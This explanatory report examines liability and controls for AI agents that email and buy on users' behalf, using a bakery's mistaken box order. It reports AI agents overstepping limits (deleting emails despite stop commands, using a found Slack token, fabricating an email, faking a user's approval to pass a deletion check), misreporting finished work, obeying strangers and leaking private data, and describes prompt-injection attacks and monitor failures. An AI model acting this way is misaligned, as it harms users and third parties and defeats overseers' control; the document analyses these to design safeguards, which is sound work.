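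The reason the agent ordered 6,000 boxes may also matter. If it added a zero by accident, a court could treat this like a clerk's typing error, which is a mistake about the quantity and so about a term. But if the agent chose 6,000 because the boxes were cheaper in bulk, the email contains the number it intended, and the baker's mistake was to believe that her software would follow instructions. That seems close to the mistake argued unsuccessfully in *Quoine*. The supplier sees the same email in both cases, so it would be odd if the baker's duty to pay depended on the agent's reasoning. This is an argument for article 8's approach, which is based on what each side could reasonably have expected.

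#### At €40 a box

If the agent also agreed to pay €40 for each box, the bill would come to €240,000. Pure strict attribution would still make the baker pay, which is the clearest reason not to adopt it without exceptions. Apparent authority would probably protect her, because no reasonable supplier would believe that a small bakery had authorised anyone to spend that much on cardboard. A supplier's clerk who read the order would also see that something had gone wrong, so the rule on known errors would protect the baker too.

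If the supplier's own software accepted the order, the majority in *Quoine* would look at the people who wrote or ran it. Unless they had set it up to profit from buyers' mistakes, the baker could lose. Mance would let her out of the contract if the supplier could be restored to its earlier position. That is harder once the boxes have left the warehouse, and it would be fair to make her pay for the wasted freight. The result under Article 8 is less clear. A reasonable person reading the order would have known it was a mistake, but a court would have to decide whether to treat a supplier that leaves its orders to software as if somebody had read them. It should, because otherwise a supplier could avoid the rule by having nobody read its orders.

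In 2003 an online shop in Singapore accidentally advertised laser printers worth nearly S$4,000 each for S$66, and its system automatically confirmed orders from six buyers for more than 1,600 of them. The buyers lost in the Court of Appeal because they had known the price was a mistake. They had placed the orders themselves, so it was clear whose knowledge counted.

#### Signed by Anna

In a final version, the price is normal, but the agent signs the order for 6,000 boxes with the name of Anna, the bakery's purchasing manager, who has never seen it. Under strict attribution, the order is the bakery's regardless of the name on it, because the bakery used the agent.

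On the employee view, it matters how the supplier came to trust the name. If the bakery lists Anna as its buyer and gave the agent access to her mailbox, the bakery's own conduct made the order look genuine, and it will probably have to pay. If the agent invented a purchasing director who doesn't exist, the bakery did nothing to suggest that such a person could sign, and the supplier can rely only on the bakery's address and any earlier dealings. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a company to a forged signature it did nothing to encourage.

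The false name also makes the error harder to notice. A supplier that knows software wrote an order may question an extra zero, but if the order seems to come from an experienced buyer, the supplier will assume she meant it. The bakery therefore has a weaker claim to be excused. An agent's impersonation of an employee should not give its user a better way out of the contract.

Anna shouldn't have to pay for the boxes herself, since the order was for the bakery and she never claimed any authority. She may still have to explain to her employer and the supplier why her name is on the order. The two Andon Labs employees whose names went on the emails to Stockholm's licensing office were in a similar position, although those emails weren't purchases.

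Together, these cases favour strict attribution as the normal rule, with relief for errors that the supplier noticed or anyone reading the order would have noticed. Only the baker can stop the agent from sending a plausible but wrong order. When the order is absurd, a two-minute call from the supplier takes less effort than any control the baker could install. Apparent authority often leads to the same results, and is most useful when the principal has told suppliers what the agent may not do.

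### When the customer is a consumer

Consumers depend less on the law of mistake than the baker does. In the UK and the EU, someone who buys goods online for private use can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. A parent whose agent orders 6,000 party balloons can send them back, though possibly at her own expense. The right has exceptions, including goods made to order and food that spoils quickly, and it doesn't cover a bakery buying supplies.

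In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says that a business dealing with consumers is as responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

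The guidance uses refunds as an example. An agent that processes them has to respect the shop's own terms and customers' legal rights, such as those over faulty goods. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's conversations. A British shop whose agent ignored refund requests to save money, as Claude Opus 5 did in Andon Labs' simulation, couldn't defend itself by saying it had never told the agent to do so.

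This settles more than *Moffatt* did, since it comes from a regulator that can impose fines and covers agents that act as well as chatbots that answer. But it is the CMA's account of existing law, not a court's decision, and it deals only with consumers, so it wouldn't help the box supplier collect its €2,400. It is also written for businesses that use agents to sell. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper the CMA published the same day, reports that most consumer AI has so far only supported decisions and left the action to the user. As more people let agents buy for them, buyers who never saw what they ordered will test the 14-day right.

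### Passing the loss along

Once the baker has paid the supplier, she may want the money back from the software firm that runs her agent, and the firm may want it from the company that developed the model. The Model Law doesn't affect these claims, which depend mostly on the parties' contracts with each other.

Those contracts often limit what the software supplier has to pay. Suppose the baker's subscription costs €30 a month and the terms cap compensation at one year's fees. The 5,400 surplus boxes cost her €2,160, but unless the law where she trades makes the cap unenforceable, she can recover no more than €360, even if she proves that the firm's code added the zero. A large company might negotiate a higher cap, but a bakery that clicks "accept" can't.

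She might argue that the software firm was itself her legal agent and had a duty to follow her instructions. A firm can be an agent in law even though its program can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job discrimination case, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that the software company Workday could plausibly be the agent of employers that had given it the task of screening applicants. The ruling came early in the case and under employment law, so it doesn't show that a purchasing service owes its subscribers an agent's duties.

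California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, the bill that created the section, became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. AB 316 (California Legislature, 2025) stops a defendant from avoiding that rule by blaming the AI. The person suing still has to prove her case, and the defendant may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or shares the blame with someone else.

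The forbidden defence may be hard to tell apart from the permitted ones. A developer can't say that the agent did it on its own, but it can say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and in many cases both statements will describe the same event. To argue about foreseeability, the parties at least have to discuss what the developer knew from its tests and what the operator did about it. A firm that had seen its agent multiply orders in testing would struggle to call the 6,000 boxes unforeseeable.

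*California § 1714.46* (2025) probably won't help the supplier's claim against the baker much. It concerns "harm to the plaintiff" and is in the part of the code on obligations imposed by law, whereas the duty to pay for the boxes comes from a contract. It is more likely to help someone in Moffatt's position, who lost money by relying on a false statement, or an outsider whom an agent has falsely accused.

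The baker will also have to show where the extra zero came from. She may have typed it herself, the operator's code may have altered the number, or the model may have misread her message. A supplier that planted an instruction in its own email to make the agent order more can hardly hold her to the contract. The operator usually holds the logs that would settle this, so the baker should make sure her subscription entitles her to a copy before she lets the agent place orders.

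## Does it work to have a person approve each message?

The baker could have avoided the argument over 6,000 boxes by reading the order before it went out. An operator can require such a check with an approval step, where the agent must wait until a person accepts an action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build approval steps into their agents. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting an AI model approve actions.

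### What the products ask

Claude used to ask before sending email from a user's Gmail account, unless the user had changed the setting. An update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that in late October 2026 the company began making Auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude can then send, reply and forward without asking, unless the check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to see every email before it is sent can switch to Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the tool to "Always ask". Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* locates these settings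 in the Connectors menu, which lists read-only tools separately from those that write or delete.

Claude's browser extension has the same two modes and a third that skips all checks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude may not buy anything in any mode, and always needs permission to enter sensitive information. Sending a message is neither banned nor always subject to permission, but Anthropic advises users to stay close, or go back to approving each step, when the work includes "messages sent as you".

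OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels of permission for connected apps. At the strictest level, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything, and at the loosest it performs every supported action without asking. OpenAI lists sending an email and making a purchase among the actions that may need extra review. Before such an action, the user may see a card that names the app and describes what ChatGPT is about to do, with buttons to decline or to allow it once. Some personal accounts also get an "Always allow" button, and one click on it can stop further approval requests for that account. OpenAI doesn't offer this button to people whose employer manages their workspace.

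Companies can also build shared agents in ChatGPT. By default, these need a person's approval before they change or send anything, but the agent's author can alter that, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. The author may not be the employee whose name appears under the emails. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can let a second model handle approvals, including requests to use connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. By contrast, ChatGPT's agent has a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain websites.

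Google does not promise that its agents will always ask for approval. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* describes Spark, an agent that can run tasks on a schedule, as "designed to ask" before it sends a communication, buys something or submits a web form. But a user who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from doing something she didn't intend. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the browser agent might complete a purchase without permission and that the user is responsible if it does.

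Even a working approval step shows the user only what the agent has written. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.6 made up an email and forwarded it. The draft would have looked normal to a reviewer, who would have had to open the inbox to discover that the original email didn't exist.

### How many actions have a human behind them?

For a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' programs had made through its public interface for developers. Claude classified each call based on the instructions and conversation around it. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 73%, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

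The 73% is probably too high. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human, but sometimes reported one when there was none. For example, a conversation can contain a person's message because a program is moderating that message. But some customers may have staff who check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

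The sample also counts tool calls, so a coding session with 300 file edits weighs as much as 300 separate emails. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. And the percentages don't show whether people were supervising the irreversible actions, since all of that 0.8% could be among the 27% of calls with no human involved.

Anthropic also studied complete sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of its turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

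Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it work. That's plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. Most interruptions don't seem to be meant to prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

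### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. In manual mode, 720 of them would have paused for a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%. Even an attentive person would probably approve almost every request, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

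A better test is to plant a bad request and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

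Reviewers missed more as they tired, but they were already missing about five in six dangerous commands before fatigue set in. They also added very little to the automated check. They caught only six commands that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic designed this study and sells the automated check. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, while the baker pays for her own boxes. Shell commands are also harder to read than emails, where a layperson can see that "we accept 6,000 boxes" has one zero too many. But many errors in emails don't show in the text, such as an endorsement that a charity never gave, so it's hard to guess whether someone reviewing emails would do better than 13.6%.

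Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output when they should check it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid performed worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice even though their instruments correctly contradicted it.

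Many users also turn off approval prompts. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues saw similar behavior at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. The equivalent for email would be permanently approving every action in the mailbox.

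People are pickier about plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of these rejections are surely ordinary editing, but they show that people do read when asked what they want done. The baker might learn more from a plan to "ask these twelve firms for a price, and order nothing" than from twelve separate drafts, though she would still miss any false sentence the agent wrote later.

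### When the agent does not ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw go through her inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation to fit the model's working memory, and Yue says the instruction was lost then. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her Mac mini and killed the program.

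The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored the later messages. Perhaps the program didn't pass them on until a batch of deletions had finished. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had broken it. That reply is only weak evidence against her explanation that the instruction was lost, because she had just restated the rule in her question.

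Yue had given the agent an instruction in the conversation rather than setting up an approval step. If the operator's program holds every request to delete or send until somebody clicks a button, condensing the conversation can't remove that step, because the program enforces it. The agent later saved the rule in its memory file, which makes the rule more likely to be in its context next time, but the model can still fail to follow it. Yue was also lucky that the agent was deleting emails, since people can usually recover them from the trash. If it had been answering her mail, hundreds of people would have received the replies.

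Models also overstep when they haven't lost an instruction. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case at Anthropic in which the model had no tool for querying an internal knowledge base. It found a Slack access token on the computer and used it to message a question-answering bot in a public channel from the user's account. The question was harmless, but the user hadn't approved sending a message in their name. In a later case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked the attempt.

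On the closest published measures, newer models do better or at least no worse. Anthropic flagged no problem with unauthorised contact in Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 did less "sandbox-breaking", or leaving its closed test environment. The clearest improvement is in false reports about finished work, which fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1. This helps users who check the agent's summary instead of each step. But an operator can't use any of these scores to work out how many unapproved emails her agent will send.

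Fable 5.1 once got past a check on deletions by making up a quotation in which the user approved. Approval therefore has to come from the person's click, not from text the agent can write. Anthropic's automated check applies the same idea. According to Anthropic, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

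The checking model doesn't receive what the tools return either, including the contents of the inbox. It could detect that the agent was writing to a firm the baker never mentioned, but not that a forwarded delivery confirmation had no original.

The check can also mistake a user's words for consent. On 52 real cases in which a coding agent had overstepped, it let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. If a baker writes "sort out the boxes for Friday", the check could likewise treat that as permission to place an order.

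### Two hundred messages a day

Suppose an agent drafts 200 messages a day and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer spends 30 seconds on each message and catches 70% of the errors. (The figures in this example are invented unless a source is named.) The review takes her 100 minutes a day. She stops an average of 2.8 of the four wrong messages each day, so 1.2 are sent, or six in a five-day week.

Now suppose she reads only messages to new recipients, messages that contain a commitment, and official filings. There are 30 of these a day, and they include two of the four errors, because the agent knows less about strangers and has more to get wrong. At the same speed, she needs 15 minutes. She misses an average of 0.6 errors in this group, as before, and both errors in the routine messages. Reading the other 170 messages would have taken 85 minutes and stopped an average of 1.4 errors, or about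 an hour of work per error.

She could also spend three minutes on each of the 30, long enough to open the original email or check a price. Assume this raises her catch rate to 90%.

| Per day (invented figures) | Reads all 200 quickly | Reads 30 slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 100 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Errors missed among the 30 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Errors missed among the other 170 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

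Slow reading lets through more errors in total, but fewer in messages to strangers, commitments and filings. On these figures, it's the better choice if an error in that group does more than three and a half times as much damage as a routine one. An unwanted order for 6,000 boxes easily exceeds that ratio when compared with a reminder that gives the wrong opening hours.

The case for reading everything depends heavily on the reviewer catching 70% of wrong messages. If she caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop about one wrong message every two days with her 100 minutes of reading. At the 5% that testers caught after 50 prompts, she would stop one a week, and she would reach her fiftieth message within 25 minutes.

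Selective review has its own weakness, because something has to pick out the 30 messages. A program can easily tell whether an address is new, but a commitment is harder to recognise, because "that works for us, go ahead" mentions neither a price nor an order. Some routine messages are dangerous too. If a regular customer asks whether a cake contains nuts, a wrong answer could do more harm than any order, so the baker should also review questions about allergies.

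### When is it too late to step in?

Anthropic concludes from its autonomy study that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. It advises against rules that require such approval, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Willison's argument that a person should review a message before it takes up a stranger's time seems to support approving each message.

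Anthropic is right about approving everything, as its planted commands showed. But its evidence for intervening later comes mostly from programming, and the company points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. A programmer who stops an agent halfway through a change can discard the change, but the last chance to stop an email to a stranger usually comes just before it is sent. Applying Anthropic's principle to that email therefore leads to much the same rule as Willison's.

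Other outbound actions leave more time to correct a mistake. The baker can easily cancel an order for boxes until the supplier starts printing them. She can withdraw an application for outdoor seating before the police decide, although any time an official has spent studying the drawing is lost. If the agent gives a regular customer the wrong collection time, a second message the same afternoon usually corrects the error.

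Stepping in after an agent has sent an accusation to the police or a journalist does little, because a retraction doesn't make the reader forget the name of the accused. The same is true of confidential files sent to the wrong firm. Deleting a public post doesn't remove the copies people have made, and ending a phone call doesn't undo a false statement the listener has already heard.

Reviewing messages after they are sent has one advantage over approving them one at a time. Someone who reads a week's outgoing mail in one sitting can catch errors that build up across messages, such as the Village's growing claims about Heifer or a second round of requests to the same forty firms. Prior approval suits individual messages that can't be taken back.

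Permission to intervene is also not enough if the person has no way to do it. Yue was watching her agent and knew it was going wrong, but she couldn't stop it from her phone. Google gives a similar warning about tasks that run while the user is offline. Nobody can intervene when an agent works through the night while its user sleeps, so the baker should have hers hold its first emails to new suppliers until she has read them in the morning. The delay will rarely matter, because few packaging firms answer requests for quotes overnight.

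## What limits can be built into an agent's email and web access?

The baker can be sure her agent's emails will wait until morning only if the operator's program holds them, because a model can lose an instruction, as Yue's agent did. A program can enforce an approval step, as well as several other limits that take less of her time.

### What a rule in the prompt can do

After the Christmas emails, the AI Village's organisers added a line to the agents' prompt telling them not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith reported that the agents were so far "taking it on board". Willison at first thought this a poor solution, because the organisers could have switched off the agents' Google accounts. He then realised that switching off the accounts wouldn't be enough either, because each agent controls a computer with an open browser and could sign up for free webmail elsewhere.

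The organisers also had reason to keep the accounts, because they wanted to see how well agents ran a merchandise shop or organised an event, and both tasks need email.

A rule in the prompt covers every route an agent might take, including ones nobody thought of. It can also use concepts that a program can't easily test, such as whether an email is "unsolicited", which takes more judgement than checking an address against a list. So the Village needed its prompt rule, though it could also have blocked the large webmail sites.

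The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates what an agent can do (its action-space) from how far it decides for itself (its autonomy). The action-space depends on the agent's tools and permissions, while autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A rule in the prompt affects only autonomy, so the agent is still able to take the forbidden action.

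An agent's promises and written instructions can do little to limit what it does. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on OpenClaw and had email accounts. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes one agent that announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who spoke to it. It had no tool for ignoring messages, so its promise had no effect. OpenClaw also keeps an agent's operating instructions in files that the agent can edit, so anyone who persuades the agent to edit them can change its rules.

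### Drafts, delays and caps

Draft-only access is the strictest limit on email. The agent writes messages, but they go out only when a person sends them. Reviewing drafts takes time, and tired reviewers let most errors through. Gmail's standard permission for creating drafts also allows sending, so an operator who grants it must make sure that her own program gives the agent no way to send.

Delaying outgoing email is less burdensome. Gmail's "undo send" waits up to 30 seconds before the email leaves, and an operator's program can wait an hour. Recall after delivery is much more limited. Outlook, for example, can recall an email only inside the sender's own organisation.

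Delaying an agent's emails and orders stops an error only if a person or the agent notices it in time. Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, often tried to cancel its own orders in emails marked "EMERGENCY". If those orders had still been in a queue, it could have deleted them without contacting the supplier. Nobody has published how soon Mona noticed its mistakes, so it's unclear how long the delay would have needed to be. A delay can also make an order miss a deadline.

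Caps on volume stop an agent from repeating an action indefinitely. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to emails it had already answered because it had no instructions on when to stop. They eventually restricted it to unread messages. A limit of one reply per incoming email would have prevented the repeat replies from the start.

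It's easy to set an email cap too high. The Village's agents attempted about 300 emails in two weeks, or only 21 a day among four agents. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent its three thank-you notes at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43, so a limit of ten an hour would not have stopped it. LatticeFlow AI, which has reposted Singapore's list of controls for agents, gives 50 calls to outside software per task as an example of a cap. That would allow 50 emails if each call sent one. A cap on new recipients, say three a week, would protect strangers better. But a cap applies to good and bad messages alike, so it could stop a bakery from answering all forty cake enquiries it gets before Easter.

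### Whom the agent may write to, and what it may promise

An allow-list would have spared Pike completely, because the program blocks email to any address that isn't on a list of approved ones. It also helps when someone has tricked the agent, because the agent can't send the baker's files to an unapproved address. It doesn't protect the people on the list, who may still receive false statements or the same question twice.

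An agent limited to a list of approved contacts can't email anyone new. Operators will be tempted to let it reply to anybody who writes first. A customer-facing agent probably needs that exception, but it allows any stranger to start a conversation with the agent. Approving a whole domain such as gmail.com is worse, since it approves everyone with an account there.

Templates limit what an agent can write in an email. To place an order for a bakery, the agent fills in a product, a quantity and a delivery date, and the program writes the rest. The program can then check each field, which is far easier than deciding whether "that works for us, go ahead" commits the bakery to something. However, the agent can't negotiate within a template, and it can still enter an excessive quantity, such as 6,000, unless the field has a maximum.

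Templates protect the baker better if she tells her suppliers that the bakery orders only on its numbered form, because an informal "go ahead" then carries less apparent authority. Somebody also has to keep the templates correct. The standards for official letters and emails in Australian Government Architecture call for each template to have an owner, an approval process, a review date and a version history. A bakery needs fewer controls, but an old price in a template will go out in every email until someone changes it.

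With a separate sender identity, the agent writes from its own address, and the program adds the name and signature. The agent can't send mail from an employee's account or read the employee's old correspondence, which limits what a mistake can expose. It could still sign a free-text message "Best wishes, Anna", and the program would have to search for staff names to catch that.

An agent's emails should name whoever is responsible for the agent, so that people don't blame the model's developer, as some did for the email to Pike.

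### The browser and the record

These limits are all built into the email tool, so an agent with an ordinary browser can bypass them. IMDA points out that an agent using a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them, without a tool defined for each action. For most purchasing work, the operator can replace the browser with a tool that fetches a page's text but can't log in, type or submit. If the agent needs a browser, the operator can restrict it to named sites and store only the passwords the agent needs.

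Limiting the agent to reading web pages stops it from sending webmail or submitting contact forms. It also stops the agent from ordering through the supplier's web shop or applying through the police's permit service, so a person has to do those jobs. Reading still carries some risk, because requesting a page gives the site some information. If the agent can run its own programs, as the agents in Shapira's study could, the operator has to limit the whole machine's network connection, since a program can send email without a browser.

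Logs don't prevent mistakes, but they let the operator find out what happened, which she needs to know to apologise to the right people or dispute a wrong figure with a supplier. The Australian standards ask agencies to record what they sent, when, through which channel and to whom. They also ask agencies to monitor complaints and bounced emails. Monitoring bounces would have exposed the Village's problem within a day, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

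An agent's log should also show what the agent read before it wrote a message. Willison could trace the email sent to Pike only because the Village stores its agents' work step by step. The log has to be kept where the agent can't change it, because an agent's own reports can be wrong. In Shapira's study, an agent reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had removed only its own email program, and its owner found the email still in the mailbox.

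Logs contain other people's messages, so they create a privacy risk and need a deletion date. Someone also has to read them. For small organisations without a central logging system, GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests daily log files and a weekly manual review. An hour a week would probably be enough for a small business such as a bakery.

### When incoming text gives the orders

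Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers can mark which parts come from the user and train the model to give those parts priority, but the model still has to judge each time whether a sentence in an email is information or an instruction.

Filters that look for such text help against careless attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Operators therefore have to plan for the filter to fail.

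The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent can send. If the agent can only summarise the baker's inbox, the instruction gives her a bad summary. If it can also send email, the same instruction may make it send her customers' details to a stranger or deceive them in the bakery's name. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report that a customer-service chatbot could be made to send a fraudulent email to another person from the company's support address. The recipient of such an email has little reason to distrust it.

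SRLabs' *AI Security*, a page on which a security firm advertises its tests, lists three things that prompt injection needs to cause damage: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta turned much the same list into a design rule in October 2025. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that its operator can't trust.
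- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs some other reliable way to validate them.

The baker's agent has all three as soon as she connects it to her mailbox. She could split the work between two agents. One reads and summarizes incoming mail but can't send anything. The other sends orders from a stock list she keeps and never sees a stranger's email. This only helps if the reading agent can't pass free text to the ordering agent, because an instruction hidden in an email could be carried over in the summary.

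The rule is easy to remember and check, which makes it useful to people who aren't security specialists. It's less convincing as a guarantee, because an agent without private data can still read a malicious page and then send unwanted messages to a thousand strangers. The rule is also designed to stop attackers, but no attacker was involved when the Village's agents invented Heifer's endorsement.

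A stronger approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich describe one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the baker asks the agent to send her accountant the price in the packaging firm's latest email. One model receives only her request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the price and send it to the accountant. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the price. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks those values against fixed rules before sending anything.

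If the supplier's email contains an instruction to write to somebody else, the model that reads the email can't carry it out, and the model that chose the steps never sees it. The supplier can still lie about the price, but it can't add a recipient unless the baker's request allowed the recipient to be taken from the email.

An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace messaging, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The protected agent also used nearly three times as much text in the typical task, so it costs more to run. Seven points is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But somebody has to write the rules about which data may go where, and the design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. It is less suited to a request such as "deal with whatever the supplier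 asks for", because the agent would have to take its plan from the supplier's email.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

An outsider may be able to give an agent orders without hiding them. In Shapira's study, each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it. Other people asked the agents to run commands, move files and hand over emails, and the agents mostly complied if the request didn't look harmful. One agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it sent him nine emails between other people.

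Another agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's mail, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank account details and medical information. A third declined to arrange a meeting with its owner because it found the request suspicious, but revealed his private email address in its reply. These agents distinguished between suspicious and innocent requests but had no settled idea of whose requests they should act on.

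An agent spotted an impostor posing as its owner in a channel where it had already dealt with him, because it checked his account number. In a new private channel, it accepted him as the owner and, on his orders, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. The researchers suggest storing the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions. Since the impostor had those instructions deleted, it would be safer for the program running the model to check the number before the model reads the message.

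The study shows that such failures happen but can't show how often, because the researchers were trying to cause them, had given the agents unrestricted control of their machines, and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Four of the six agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and the other two on Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may be more cautious. But a shop whose agent answers customers can't follow OpenClaw's advice, because customers are untrusted people who talk to the agent directly.

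A program that scans outgoing mail for identity and account numbers would probably have caught the forwarded email, and an agent with its own mailbox would have had less to forward. An operator can also limit outsiders to a short list of requests, such as booking a table or asking about an order, and have the agent accept any other request only from the owner's account.

### How Singapore's framework treats official communication

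The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework of Khoo and colleagues, developed partly by Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, defines "official communication" as writing and directly publishing messages that formally represent an organisation to outsiders, without human oversight. GovTech's *For AI Developers* puts any system that autonomously emails others in this category. If one agent in a group can do this, the whole system has the capability, so an operator can't avoid the category by giving the email tool to a single agent that acts on instructions from the others.

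Khoo and colleagues recommend four controls for agents that send messages, graded by importance. An organisation must require human approval for messages on sensitive matters and must keep the agent to standard processes with predefined templates. It should, where practical, give recipients another channel for questions and feedback. For high-risk systems, it is a "best practice" to declare at the start of the message that an AI wrote it.

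The first two make a good core for any policy. The grading of disclosure looks too lenient. Disclosure is generally a legal duty in the EU, so a provider there couldn't treat it as optional. The other channel deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it helps the outsider directly. For example, a supplier who doubts an order for 6,000 boxes can telephone someone.

The term "sensitive matters" is the weakness, because an application for a few café tables doesn't sound sensitive, yet that application contained the invented drawing. GovTech Singapore's older list, *Capability Risks*, had five risks under official communication, including sending personal or sensitive data. The newer register has two, and covers leaked data under other capabilities. An operator who reads only the communication entry could miss leaked data, the failure that Shapira's agents showed most clearly.

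Under the framework, organisations also score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and drop those below a threshold. On GovTech's sample scale, a loss under $10,000 scores 2 for impact, and a typical e-commerce firm would set aside anything under 3. Mona's bad orders together probably cost less than $10,000. But the scale also gives a 3 for temporary inconvenience to people, so the risks would stay on the café's list if it counted the inconvenience to the police officer and the supplier's clerk.

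### A policy for a small café

Suppose a café owner lets an agent handle the café's email. The agent has its own address and a tool that reads web pages, but no browser or other way to run programs. It takes instructions only from the owner's account. The program that runs the agent holds every email for ten minutes before sending it, allows 40 a day, and keeps a log that the agent can't edit. These numbers are only examples, and a busier café would need different ones.

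| Message | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies about opening hours, the menu and table bookings | Sends freely | Templates, one reply per email received |
| Repeat orders from known suppliers | Sends freely, once per supplier in 24 hours | Order form with listed products, a maximum quantity and daytime delivery |
| Cancelling an order | Sends freely, once per order | Template with a plain subject line |
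| First message to a new address, or first order of a product | Waits for the owner | Allow-list and product list |
| Complaints, refunds, allergies, staff matters and anything else without a template | Waits for the owner | The program holds all free text |
| Applications and letters to authorities | Agent never sends; the owner checks and submits its draft | No access to official websites, blocked addresses |
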